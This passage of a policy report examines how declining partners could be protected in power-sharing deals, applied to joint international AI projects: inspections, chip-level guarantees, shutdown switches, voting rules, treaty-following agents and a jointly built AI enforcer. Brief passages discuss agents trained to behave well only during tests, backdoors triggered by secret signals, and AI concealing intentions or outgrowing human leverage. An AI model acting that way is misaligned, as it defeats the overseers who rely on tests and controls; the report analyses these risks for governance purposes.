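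The two results are compatible because the declining player regained strength in only one of the games. In the Nanjing game, that player was strong again at the start of every round and could punish a partner who had cheated in the last one. Tingley's declining players never recovered, so a longer future only gave the other player more time to take advantage of them. A disarming party that will regain some power through a new national army is in roughly the same position as the Nanjing players, and can hope that continued dealings will deter its opponent from cheating. A party that will not recover its power is in the position of Tingley's players.

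The declining player cannot slow the other's rise in either game. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe a new experiment in which the declining player can use economic sanctions to do this. They will also vary how closely the two economies are linked, assuming that closer links make both sides richer but shift power faster.

### Keeping a bargain that nobody enforces

Some people keep an agreement even when they could gain by breaking it. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) had 198 students compete in fixed pairs for a one-dollar prize 30 times. Each pair could let a coin flip decide who got the prize, but the loser could reject the result. After a rejection, both players would spend money to improve their chances of winning. A loser who cared only about that round's money would always reject the result.

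Pairs avoided conflict in 54 percent of rounds when the experimenters imposed the coin flip, 41 percent when it was optional and free, and 20 percent when each player had to pay five cents to use it. The last figure was low because both players agreed to the flip only about a quarter of the time. But when they did pay for it, both players accepted the result 76 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when the flip was optional and free.

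Kimbrough and colleagues think the best explanation is that paying the fee showed a willingness to cooperate. That fits Hoddie and Hartzell's argument that concessions involving real sacrifice are a credible sign of commitment. But the fee also left many more pairs fighting, so the result doesn't show that peacemakers should demand more sacrifices. Doing so may make the parties that settle more likely to keep the agreement, but fewer may settle.

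Power does not shift in this game. A player who loses one flip has an even chance of winning the next, so losing is much easier to accept than it would be for a declining party. Games in which one side can take advantage of the other also give less reason to expect voluntary restraint, as Quek's rising players showed. Abbink and colleagues mention another experiment, by Kimbrough and Roman Sheremeta, in which side payments reduced conflict only if they were binding.

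Students in all these experiments typically earned between $10 and $25. Such small stakes may not be much of a problem for testing the models, because the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size. But losing a few dollars is very different from being killed, so none of these games can test Walter's argument about settlements that are 95 percent safe. The students also decided alone, whereas a rebel leader has to persuade commanders and fighters who may each have something different to lose.

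### Which terms citizens would accept

Leaders who agree on terms may still have to win a referendum. In 2004 about three-quarters of Greek Cypriot voters rejected a UN plan to reunite Cyprus, while about two-thirds of Turkish Cypriots accepted it. In 2016 Colombians narrowly voted down their government's agreement with the FARC, then the country's largest rebel movement.

Researchers use conjoint experiments to estimate how much each term of a peace settlement adds to or subtracts from support. They show people complete packages and vary each term at random, so that one package might combine a rotating presidency with foreign troops and another might have neither. They then compare the choices people make across many packages. In *Citizens and Peace Mediations in Divided Societies*, Loizides, Psaltis and colleagues (2022) used this method in both Cypriot communities to look for terms that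 each could accept and to test ideas about security and credible commitments.

Guarantees are an especially difficult subject in Cyprus. A 1960 treaty made Britain, Greece and Turkey guarantors of the island's independence. In 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup there, and Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded. Many Turkish Cypriots see Turkey as their protector, while many Greek Cypriots see it as the main threat. In Walter's account, a guarantor can favour one side, but if one community fears the guarantor, a settlement may not get the votes it needs.

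*Shaping sustainable peace* (Sudulich and colleagues, 2026) reports conjoint experiments in Cyprus and Northern Ireland. Territory divided the communities most, but some terms that offered benefits to both sides won support from both. Power-sharing institutions did not affect support, which surprised the researchers.

This is consistent with the evidence that some kinds of power sharing help to keep the peace. A reserved ministry or a place in the high command mainly protects leaders and fighters, who can restart a war, and most voters will never hold such a post. If voters are indifferent, negotiators have more freedom to design these institutions around the fears of the armed parties. But power sharing has been an issue in both places for decades, and people elsewhere might react more strongly to a new proposal.

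Psaltis, Loizides and colleagues (2025) also found support for joint benefits. In *Natural resources co-management, green transition and divided societies*, they identified packages that a majority of Greek Cypriot voters would accept, including cooperation with Turkey on energy. Such cooperation could make a settlement more stable as well as more popular if both sides would lose income by breaking it. The effect on stability depends on who controls the pipes and cables, as the dispute between Sudan and South Sudan over oil showed, and a survey of voters cannot measure it.

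People who choose a package on a screen also don't have to hand in a weapon, leave a house or live under its terms, and they have not yet heard a campaign against it. Polls before Colombia's referendum had pointed to a comfortable victory for the agreement.

Colombian voters do seem to have cared about political concessions to the FARC rebels. The peace agreement promised the group's new party at least ten seats in Congress for two terms, whatever its share of the vote. In a survey experiment, the peace process as a whole was more popular than its electoral terms, and support for those terms fell further when people learned that the rebels endorsed them. A party that publicly asks for a safeguard it needs can therefore make that safeguard harder to get.

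Violence after a settlement can also weaken support for the next one. In another experiment, in 2022, 1,466 Colombians saw recent news of violence along with competing political messages about who was to blame. Messages that blamed the rebels made people less willing to support future peace deals, presumably including deals with groups that had broken no promise.

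## Proposals for an outside guarantor of a shared AI

In Quek's laboratory game, a computer that enforced players' promises made fighting much less common. This worked because neither player could switch it off or overpower it. States that share control of an AI would need a guarantor with similar power over all of them. So far such guarantors exist only as designs and have not been tested against a rising power.

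### The missing stronger outsider

Walter expects a guarantor to have its own stake in the outcome, to show its resolve, and to be at least as strong as the side it may have to punish. In Forethought's proposed AGI project, the United States is the member best able to break the agreement, and no outside state is clearly stronger. China comes closest, but it would probably be the project's main rival, and the smaller members might fear Chinese protection more than American dominance. If the United States and China ran a project together, no outside state would be of comparable strength.

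An international organisation would have the same difficulty. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write that a trusted third party would be the ideal way to inspect AI projects and even enforce rules on them, but that it is extremely hard to find or create one that every major power would trust with that authority.

The gap could widen after the partners sign, so a guarantor that was strong enough at the signing could be far too weak ten years later. In the earlier bargaining example, an expected penalty of 20 was enough to stop the government from attacking. Suppose AI makes the prize worth 1,000 instead of 100, while the 40/60 split, the rebels' 10 percent chance of winning and the costs of war stay the same. The government would then get 890 from attacking and 600 from complying, so the expected penalty would have to be 290.

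The smaller partners could try to punish a violation themselves by withholding chips or chip-making machines. But AI may make those supplies easier to replace, so a declining partner would have the least leverage when it most needed it.

### What inspectors could detect

The most familiar option is to send inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how states could check where each other's AI chips are, whether a known data centre is carrying out a large training run, and whether a model's test results are genuine.

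Finding the chips is the easiest of these. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave, and they could start immediately if governments let them in. Servers in known places could also check roughly where a new chip is by sending it a message and timing its reply, since a fast reply would show that the chip was nearby. The chip would sign the reply with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and many small sites can now train a model together.

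Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. One method is to have the owner account for enough computing time that too little is left for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If a forbidden run would take 2 million, the owner has to account for more than 5.2 million chip-hours of permitted work. Inspectors could check the owner's records by rerunning some of the declared jobs, but they would need a computing site that both sides trusted not to leak the owner's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

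A cruder method is to restrict the connections between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but would have only a very slow link to the outside. The link could carry the text that people send to a model and the model's answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model across many groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but would not have to see any code.

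To test a model, both sides could agree on the test software and run it in a protected part of the chip, where neither could read the other's secrets. This can show that the tested model is the one people are using, but not that the test measures the right thing, and methods for testing models were still immature when Scher and Thiergart wrote. They judged that most of their verification methods needed years of research, although inspectors with enough physical access could do without many of them. Interviews and whistleblower rewards could also expose violations.

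Scher and Thiergart's report does not cover how to enforce the rules once a violation is detected. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that verification works only if a state expects some punishment or retaliation for breaking the rules or for refusing to let others check. South Sudan's monitors were not backed by any such threat.

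Information can still be enough when both sides want the deal and each could respond to cheating, as Fortna's results for unarmed observers suggest. If a state cheated on an AI agreement, the obvious response would be for the others to resume their own AI development, which would restart a dangerous race. According to a simple model that Petrie and colleagues describe, an agreement should hold if a cheating state has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, the race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth at most about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

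These are roughly the break-even values. If keeping the agreement counts as 1, and a catastrophe and losing the race both count as 0, cheating is worth about 1.01 (0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5). If one partner moves so far ahead that it would have a 95 percent chance of winning, cheating is worth about 1.28 to that partner, which gains even if inspectors catch it on the first day. Good inspectors may therefore be enough to sustain an agreement among equals, but they can't sustain it once one partner has a large lead.

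An inspection body has little stake of its own and no force, so of Walter's conditions it meets at most the one about visible resolve, in the sense that a government would have to expel the inspectors publicly before it could cheat openly. It is best suited to a transition, when a country that has stopped training its own frontier models can learn from inspectors that the others have stopped too. Inspections give a declining partner early warning, which is useful only while that partner can still respond. They don't help if the others outvote it, because that breaks no rule.

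### Guarantees built into the chips

Petrie and colleagues propose replacing the trusted outsider with a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, between the chip and the outside. This processor could read everything entering or leaving the chip, encrypt it, and sign statements about it with a secret key.

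The processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single signed statement, for example that training a certain model had taken less than an agreed amount of computing. Other states could check the signature without learning the exact amount or anything about the model's design. If someone tried to open a processor's enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that wiped the signing key. The mechanism could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

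States could use the device only to verify claims. That would give them much of what inspectors offer with less intrusion, but the owner could stop cooperating at any time. States could also load rules into the guarantee processor, which would block any computation that broke them. A rule might stop every training run above a certain size unless several states had approved it. Changing the rules would require signatures from key states or from a large majority of members. The chips could also need a software update every three months or so to keep working, so a country that seized a data centre might soon be unable to use it without the other signatories' cooperation.

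A guarantee processor can reasonably be compared to a third party because it would have access to one side's secrets and report to the other only whether that side had kept the rules. Its design would be public, so all the members could examine it. With rules loaded, it would also prevent violations, much like the computer in Quek's game. Two of Walter's conditions would then matter much less, because the processor would need no stake in the outcome to act, and partners could see that it was in place before they gave anything up. The condition about strength would still apply in a different form, since the processor's enclosure would have to withstand a powerful state's best efforts to break it.

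Nobody had built the full system when Petrie and colleagues published their design in April 2025. Some commercial chips could already encrypt data while working on it and prove that they were running in a secure mode, but AI chips could not yet do this for jobs spread across many chips. Engineers still had to develop an enclosure that could withstand tampering by a government's laboratories and software that could check complicated training jobs. Governments would also have to supervise the factories. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work but expected a very secure one to take several years. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

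Partners would also worry about sabotage at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors choose about one in every thousand finished devices at random and test it thoroughly, in some cases by imaging the chip in detail. If a government had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of choosing at least one, but only a 0.1 percent chance if it had tampered with a single device. Random testing is much better at preventing secret training than theft, because secretly training a large model takes many chips, while stealing a finished model might take just one compromised device.

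To limit sabotage, two rival blocs could also each make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different results. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's processor, though both would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

A declining partner needs to know what the rules would protect. Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises a leading state could make. Under a *balance-of-power guarantee*, it would not get too far ahead of the others, perhaps because limits built into chips capped everyone's training runs or because it had to share its best models. Under a *sovereignty guarantee*, it could get as far ahead as it liked but would not build weapons that threatened the others, such as a defence that made their nuclear missiles useless. Leading states would much prefer the second, because they would give up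 less.

The second kind may not be enough for a state in permanent decline. The agreement can ban only the weapons its drafters foresee. By the time a new one appears, the lagging state may be too far behind to bargain for another rule. Aarne and Petrie conclude that lagging states may prefer to demand a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have economic and military leverage.

Balance-of-power guarantees also have gaps. A cap on the computing used for training would not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, and a country with more chips could use its AI systems to find them faster. A cap on what models can do would address this directly, but it would require tests that a determined government could not cheat.

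Access to a finished model may be the most useful term for a declining partner. The leader could install the model on guaranteed chips in the partner's territory. The partner could use it in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. Like southern Sudan's army after 2005, this protection would need little further cooperation from the stronger side. But it would lose value as the leader trained better models.

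If the chips needed updates signed by the leader to keep working, the leader could also take the model away by refusing to sign them. Petrie and colleagues' list of possible rules includes uses that nobody could later forbid, and a declining partner would want its access to be one of those uses.

No set of rules would bind everyone for good. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a country able to make advanced chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones. The guarantee would last about as long as that country needed to build a new stock. Five years, for example, would be long enough for most transitions but only a delay for a declining partner. AI that helped design and build chip factories could shorten that time.

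### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A state that relies on AI for much of its work may need the AI's help to break a treaty. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes to use this dependence. States would train their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to follow instructions loyally except those that would violate a particular treaty. Suppose a government told its agent to copy a shared model's weights to a national data centre. The agent would check the treaty, find that the other members had to agree first, and refuse to copy the weights, but it would continue its other work.

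The method would build on how AI companies already train models to follow a written list of principles. The agent would also need a way to interpret unclear terms. It could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write their own rules and set up a tribunal to settle disputes.

The article presents this as a commitment that states could verify and that would carry itself out, if they can overcome the technical, legal and political obstacles. Its main attraction is that outsiders would only have to know that a government's agents would refuse orders that broke the commitment, rather than watch every order the government gave.

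If the agent refuses, the government loses the work it wanted from it. That loss is small if officials or soldiers can easily do the job themselves, and it grows as governments hand over more of their work to AI. Aarne and Petrie note that whoever controls the AI systems in a largely automated army in effect controls the country. So this protection could strengthen as AI advances, while a partner's power to withhold chips or engineers would weaken.

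But the government that deploys an agent would normally hold its weights, and it could retrain the agent or replace it with one that had no such limits. To rely on the promise, other states would need to know that the government was running the same agent they had tested, which secure chips could help verify, and that it had no unrestricted agents elsewhere, which chip tracking could help verify. They would also need to know that the agent really had learned to refuse. This is the hardest to establish, because a government could train an agent to behave well only during tests, and Petrie and colleagues describe testing that resists this kind of deception as a very difficult open problem. Treaty-following agents would therefore need inspectors and secure chips as well.

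Scher and Thiergart considered a similar idea in 2024. They thought it was probably feasible for the AI systems of that time, given a few years and a lot of effort, but might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. If so, partners could rely on the method least for highly capable systems, which they would have the most reason to fear.

Treaties that share benefits raise a further difficulty, and the article lists enforcing such promises later among the main obstacles to agreements on AI. An agent that refuses forbidden orders can decline to help a government hide what it owes, but cannot make the government pay, because the government could simply not order the payment. The article suggests that treaties could also compel agents to act, but a state would find it much harder to accept an agent that paid out the state's money against its wishes than one that sometimes refused orders.

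An agent's training, unlike a peacekeeping mission, does not expire, so in principle it could protect a declining partner for as long as the agent was in use. But governments will replace their agents with better ones, and each time they could drop the restriction trained into the old ones. The declining partner would have to insist on checking the new agents, and by then it would be weaker than when it signed the treaty. The agents would also enforce only what the treaty said. If two-thirds of the members could lawfully change its terms, the agents would follow the new terms and the outvoted partner would have no protection.

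### An AI built to enforce the agreement

The most ambitious proposal is for rival states to build an AI together that would serve as the stronger outside guarantor they lack. They would agree on the rules it should enforce and give it enough control over weapons to stop anyone who broke those rules.

People inside a country can rely on contracts because the state enforces them. Groups of states have occasionally placed themselves under a similar authority, as the American states did when they formed a federal government. The great powers have never done so, largely because any human institution with that much force might use it for its own ends. Supporters of an AI enforcer think it could avoid this problem if its builders could show that it would apply the agreed rules, even after the leaders who signed the agreement were gone. It would be the only guarantor discussed here that might meet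 Walter's condition about strength, and its protection would not have to expire.

Such a settlement would require AI systems capable of designing and policing it, and political leaders willing to trust them with real force. Supporters expect trust to grow as governments automate their armies and economies, since leaders will then depend on AI for very serious decisions. Leaders could accept the deal without complete trust, as long as they preferred it to a preventive war or to falling hopelessly behind, and they could begin with a narrow agreement and extend it later.

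Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers a more modest version for a world with several powerful AI systems. A jointly built arbitrator would judge whether each system meant to keep its promises and tell the others, but it would not punish anyone. It would have no other goals and much more computing power than the systems it judged. Because all of them would help build it, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it.

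This arbitrator might require vast resources. Leskelä notes that scientists cannot fully explain how a worm with only 302 nerve cells works, although the human brain has tens of billions, so even an enormous advantage may not let one mind read another. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the other systems improved. Leskelä suggests that this might be acceptable if the systems needed the arbitrator only for an unstable early period, after which they would have made their most valuable commitments.

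That would suit a disarming party, but it would help a declining party only if the promises remained binding after the arbitrator left. An AI might be able to fix its future behaviour this way, but a government can't, so an arbitrator that only checked for sincerity would leave the commitment problem unsolved.

The full enforcer faces more serious objections. One partner could sabotage it during training, for instance by hiding a behaviour that only a secret signal would trigger. The others could examine the model's weights, but they could not tell from the weights alone how it would act, and any tool they used would itself need checking. Partners could watch the whole training process together and use their own AI systems to search for sabotage, and they may not need certainty if the alternative is bad enough. But these searches would favour the partner with the best AI, and the partner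 with the most to fear would be the least able to find what the others had hidden. Leskelä makes the related point that differences in ability could make it practical for one system to hide its intentions from another.

Even an honestly built enforcer would be stronger than the states it served, so it is unclear what would hold it to its task. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) examines a similar relationship, between humanity and AI in general, using a model in which the two divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, people need a quarter of them to live as well as they did before AI.

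If the AI does not care about people at all, a division of resources can leave both sides better off only if the AI would lose more than a quarter of its output without human help. This assumes that people need no more than a quarter of the resources to provide that help. Once the AI needs no help, such a division exists only if people can destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. As the AI grows more capable, any fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of its output, so in time only the AI's own concern for people protects them.

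An enforcer would therefore have to be aligned from the start, because its principals could not discipline it later. Mohseni also finds that if versions that keep more resources for themselves tend to spread, alignment lasts only while someone reliably penalises misaligned versions. That result may matter less for a single enforcer that never changes than for one the partners regularly replace, but an unchanging enforcer can't correct a mistake in its rules.

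The last objection is that an enforcer would make permanent a bargain that reflects how strong each side was when they signed. In the earlier example, the most the rebels can expect falls from 50 to 20 if they sign after their chance of winning has dropped from 40 to 10 percent. A side that is losing strength therefore needs to sign early, while its rising rival gains by waiting.

This timing is a problem because an AI capable of enforcing such an agreement may not exist until AI has already changed the balance of power. Each government also knows that a rival could win outright before then, and some might prefer to attack first. Governments could partly address this by settling the division early and using ordinary inspectors until the enforcer is ready, but a declining partner would then lack strong protection while its position worsened.

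A permanent settlement could also fail to protect people who had no part in writing it. If each country's AI systems were loyal to its leader personally, a few leaders could divide power among themselves and keep it. Zimbabwe's settlement failed to protect Nkomo's supporters, but they could hope for a different government later, which a permanent settlement could prevent.

### A panel to decide when AGI has arrived

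Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on an outside referee for one question about advanced AI: whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and for years their contracts would have limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, so they needed a way to decide when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the answer changed. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to earn the roughly $100 billion in profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled.

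In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but the panel would have to verify the declaration. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI's payments to it would end once the panel agreed. The arrangement lasted six months. Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI (2026) announced the following terms:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
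| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |

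The 2026 announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and it describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported that reading when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and years of payments would have depended on its verdict.

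The panel had a much narrower role than a guarantor, since it could answer only one question and had no power to enforce its answer. If either company had ignored the verdict, the other could have gone to court, but states in a shared AI project could not rely on courts as confidently. The companies could also replace the panel whenever they both preferred other terms. A weaker partner has less reason to worry about this if any change requires its consent and it can refuse without serious harm to itself.

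The companies' change from a verdict to fixed dates is relevant to Forethought's plan for a joint project, where the deadline for agreeing on definitive terms depends partly on when AGI arrives. Somebody would have to decide when that had happened, and a partner that expected to gain strength could argue that it hadn't, postponing the deadline while the others weakened. An independent panel might prevent this, and a fixed date would prevent it more simply. But a fixed date can't adjust to the speed of AI progress, and a declining partner could lose most of its bargaining power before then.

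## Proposals for sharing power inside a joint AI project

Partners with no strong outside guarantor would have to rely mostly on the terms of their own agreement. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan sets out such terms in a plain-English draft treaty. One of the plan's two main aims is to give the project at least a temporary monopoly on developing AGI, so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. The other is to prevent any single country from ending up in control of AI that far exceeds human abilities.

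The plan also has to be acceptable to the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) therefore describes a compromise in which other countries would have real influence over a few major decisions and the US would run everything else.

Hartzell and Hoddie's four kinds of power sharing are a convenient way to sort what the partners would get. Forethought does not use these categories, so the sorting below is an interpretation, and some terms fit loosely.

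| Kind of power sharing | Nearest terms in Forethought's plan |
|---|---|
| Political | Weighted votes, with a higher threshold for major decisions |
| Military | Split custody of the model weights, data centres in several countries, shutdown switches |
| Territorial | A promise to respect sovereignty, and limited room for members to train their own models |
| Economic | Equity, a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips |

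### Who controls the alignment target?

The nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the semiconductor supply chain. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, could join only as an ordinary member, because Forethought thinks that making it a founder would discourage China from joining.

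The US would get 52 percent of the equity and the other founders 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that do not attack members or train very large models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries and to companies.

Votes are allocated in proportion to equity, and Forethought's summary gives the US 52 percent of the votes. That figure is correct only if every share carries a vote, but companies can buy shares and cannot vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent of equity open to them, only the remaining 77 percent would carry votes, and the US would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent. That is just over the two-thirds needed to change the alignment target.

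If unsold shares carry no votes, the US might have this much voting power even before any company buys a share. It could therefore be strongest at the beginning, when the members first choose the alignment target.

It is also unclear whether the 10 percent of equity for countries in good standing would carry votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that countries receiving this equity without joining would have no vote.

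| Shares that carry no vote | US share of the votes | Further votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 14.7% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8.9% |
| The 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| Both | 77.6% | None |

A footnote to the 52 percent figure acknowledges that the plan underrepresents most of the world's people. The justification given is an assumption that the US would not accept less influence. Neither the footnote nor the main text mentions that the US could end up with a much larger share of the votes.

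The real check on the US is therefore the second test for major decisions, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The US is a founder itself, so it needs five others to agree. Any four founders can block a change, including the four semiconductor countries acting together. But if Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand sided with the US, the US would need only one of those four to reach six. A declining partner is safe only if three other founders side with it, and the US can bargain with each of them separately.

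This founders' rule appears in the plan's main text but not in the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including treaty amendments. The omission may be a mistake, but under the treaty text, a US with 67.5 percent of the votes could change the alignment target, declare that a country was no longer in good standing, or rewrite the treaty, all without any other member's consent.

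The original Intelsat had a better rule. According to Forethought's history of the organisation, the US began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but the most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so a larger American share would not have removed the need for allied support. For some decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra 12.5 percent fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but could not block them if those three sided with the US. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

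Votes also protect a partner only on matters the treaty counts as major. The draft constrains the AI's written principles, for example by requiring that the AI not be loyal to a single country or person. But filling in the details within those constraints would be an ordinary decision, which the US could make alone.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why those details could matter so much. If AI progress is fast enough, the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, and its board would probably make the final decision wherever the AI's principles were unclear. For example, if the principles told the AI to treat all members fairly and two members disagreed about what was fair, the US could apparently settle the question by itself under the draft.

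The voting system does help a declining partner in one way. Because the founders' shares are fixed, a founder would not lose votes as its economy shrank relative to the others. Forethought fixes voting power for a different reason. After AGI, a country might quickly create huge numbers of digital citizens, and if each of them had a vote, that country could take over the project.

### Allies without votes

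The US might not agree to share even this much power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a US-led project with allied governments and companies. It is modelled on the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which partners' contributions affected how early they got access and how much technology they received. The US would inform and consult its allies but make the decisions, because any voting system could cause deadlock or leave the US outvoted.

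The allies' main protection would be their freedom to leave. A threat to leave could be serious for as long as the US needed their chips and researchers. Without the US, they could combine chips and chip-making machines from East Asia and the Netherlands with British and Canadian researchers and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The allies could also bargain repeatedly, because the US-led project would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster of chips.

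But the plan treats an allied project without the US as clearly second-best, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American military protection.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a discouraging precedent. Britain and Canada gave the American project research and scientists. In 1944 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that their countries would keep collaborating after the war, but Congress ended the collaboration by law in 1946. By then the US had the bomb and no longer needed British help.

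### Locked weights and shutdown switches

Forethought's plan has three safeguards against the US taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. They are the closest equivalent to military power sharing because they affect who could win if the agreement broke down.

The first proposal is split custody of the model weights. If engineers can make it work, the project would encrypt the weights so that six of the nine founders had to cooperate to unlock them. A standard cryptographic method for this hides the key in a curve. It takes two points to fix a straight line, because many lines pass through any single point. The project would choose a curve that takes six points to fix and give each founder one point. Any six founders could then recover the key, but five would learn nothing about it.

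The second safeguard is to place only half of the computing power in the US and the rest in other founders' territory. The third is a set of switches that leaders of all the founding countries could use to shut down the data centres.

Split custody protects a model much better in storage than in use, because chips need usable weights to run it. Once six founders had unlocked the model for use in American data centres, the US could seize the buildings and try to extract a copy. Secure chips might prevent this, but if the US succeeded, the other founders could not lock that copy again.

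Encryption also doesn't protect knowledge of how to train the model. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work, and Forethought's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned. Under the treaty, the project would own the models and other intellectual property, but a government that had just seized the data centres would probably ignore that. If the original training run took four months on all of the project's chips, the US could repeat it with half of the chips and the same methods in about eight months, or sooner if AI had helped to find better methods.

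Spreading out the data centres also has drawbacks. The rival plan for a US-led project would put the main cluster inside the US, because scattered sites are less efficient, easier to spy on and harder to monitor. In an experiment it cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was distributed.

A shutdown switch can still work after the weights have left storage, as long as nobody has disabled it. Whether it would deter the leading partner depends on how much a shutdown would still hurt that partner. In the earlier bargaining example, the government got 60 by keeping the agreement and 80 by breaking it. Suppose the leading partner faces the same choice, and a shutdown would reduce its payoff by 40. A switch with a 50 percent chance of working is then just enough to make it comply. If the partner has already copied the model to secret data centres, a shutdown may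 reduce its payoff by only 10. It would then break the agreement even if the switch were certain to work, because it would still get 70.

The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to use the switches. Forethought's wording suggests that any founder could act alone. If each of the nine founders had a 2 percent chance per year of shutting the project down, either by mistake or to extract a concession, the chance of at least one shutdown in a given year would be about 17 percent.

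*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2025), suggests a more flexible switch. Several countries would regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would keep running only if enough messages arrived. If eight countries besides the US took part and three messages were required, any six of the eight could stop the data centres by staying silent. If seven were required, any two could. A lower requirement makes blackmail harder but gives less protection to a partner with few allies.

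Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power by refusing to renew the licences that keep the chips working. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this veto regularly. It is meant to give lagging states bargaining power when they ask the leader to slow down or share its technology.

Forethought acknowledges in a footnote to its plan that the US might well reject foreign switches. It suggests a milder version in which each founder would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy only those. A partner could then withdraw its contribution but could not stop the US from using its own chips.

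Any switch would probably become harder to use as people came to depend on AI. A partner might shut down a research centre, but not if the same computers also ran its hospitals and banks. The leading partner could then take power in small steps, none of which would justify so much damage. Luo's model of a ruler with repeated chances to grab power suggests that the partners should agree in advance which step would make them act.

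### Could each partner have its own AI?

Regional self-rule protected some groups after they had lost influence in the capital. Partners in a joint AI project might get similar protection if each had a separate AI system, or if each had a reserved domain, meaning a subject or territory on which only that partner could instruct the shared system. The Dutch government, for instance, might have sole authority over how the AI advised Dutch schools. Forethought's plan, the rival US-led plan and Bostrom's proposal do not include reserved domains.

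Forethought's plan mostly does the opposite, because it aims for a monopoly. Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ calculations, about 50 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. They would also have to accept oversight to show that the model could not automate much of AI research. In principle, a member could get approval for its own powerful medical or administrative AI, but the US could refuse by itself because such approvals are not on the treaty's list of major decisions.

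The project would also promise members, and other countries in good standing, not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. This promise would be hard to enforce against the US, which could veto any attempt. Enforcing the project's agreements is a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes, and the US would always have more than a third.

The rival US-led plan comes closer to giving each partner a separate system. After training a model, the project could transfer its weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member country. That body could adapt the model to local needs and provide it to users there, while inspectors checked that nobody copied it or gave it dangerous abilities. A partner would then have a working AI at home, but the licence would presumably have conditions, and the project might refuse to send the next model.

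Intelsat's members eventually won more freedom to run separate systems. The interim agreements of 1964 did not allow regional satellite networks. The permanent agreements kept the language of a single global system but added a procedure for setting up others, and regional networks were competing with Intelsat by the 1980s. Unlike a regional satellite, which is still useful if someone else has a better one, a regional AI might protect its owner much less if a rival's AI could outwit it.

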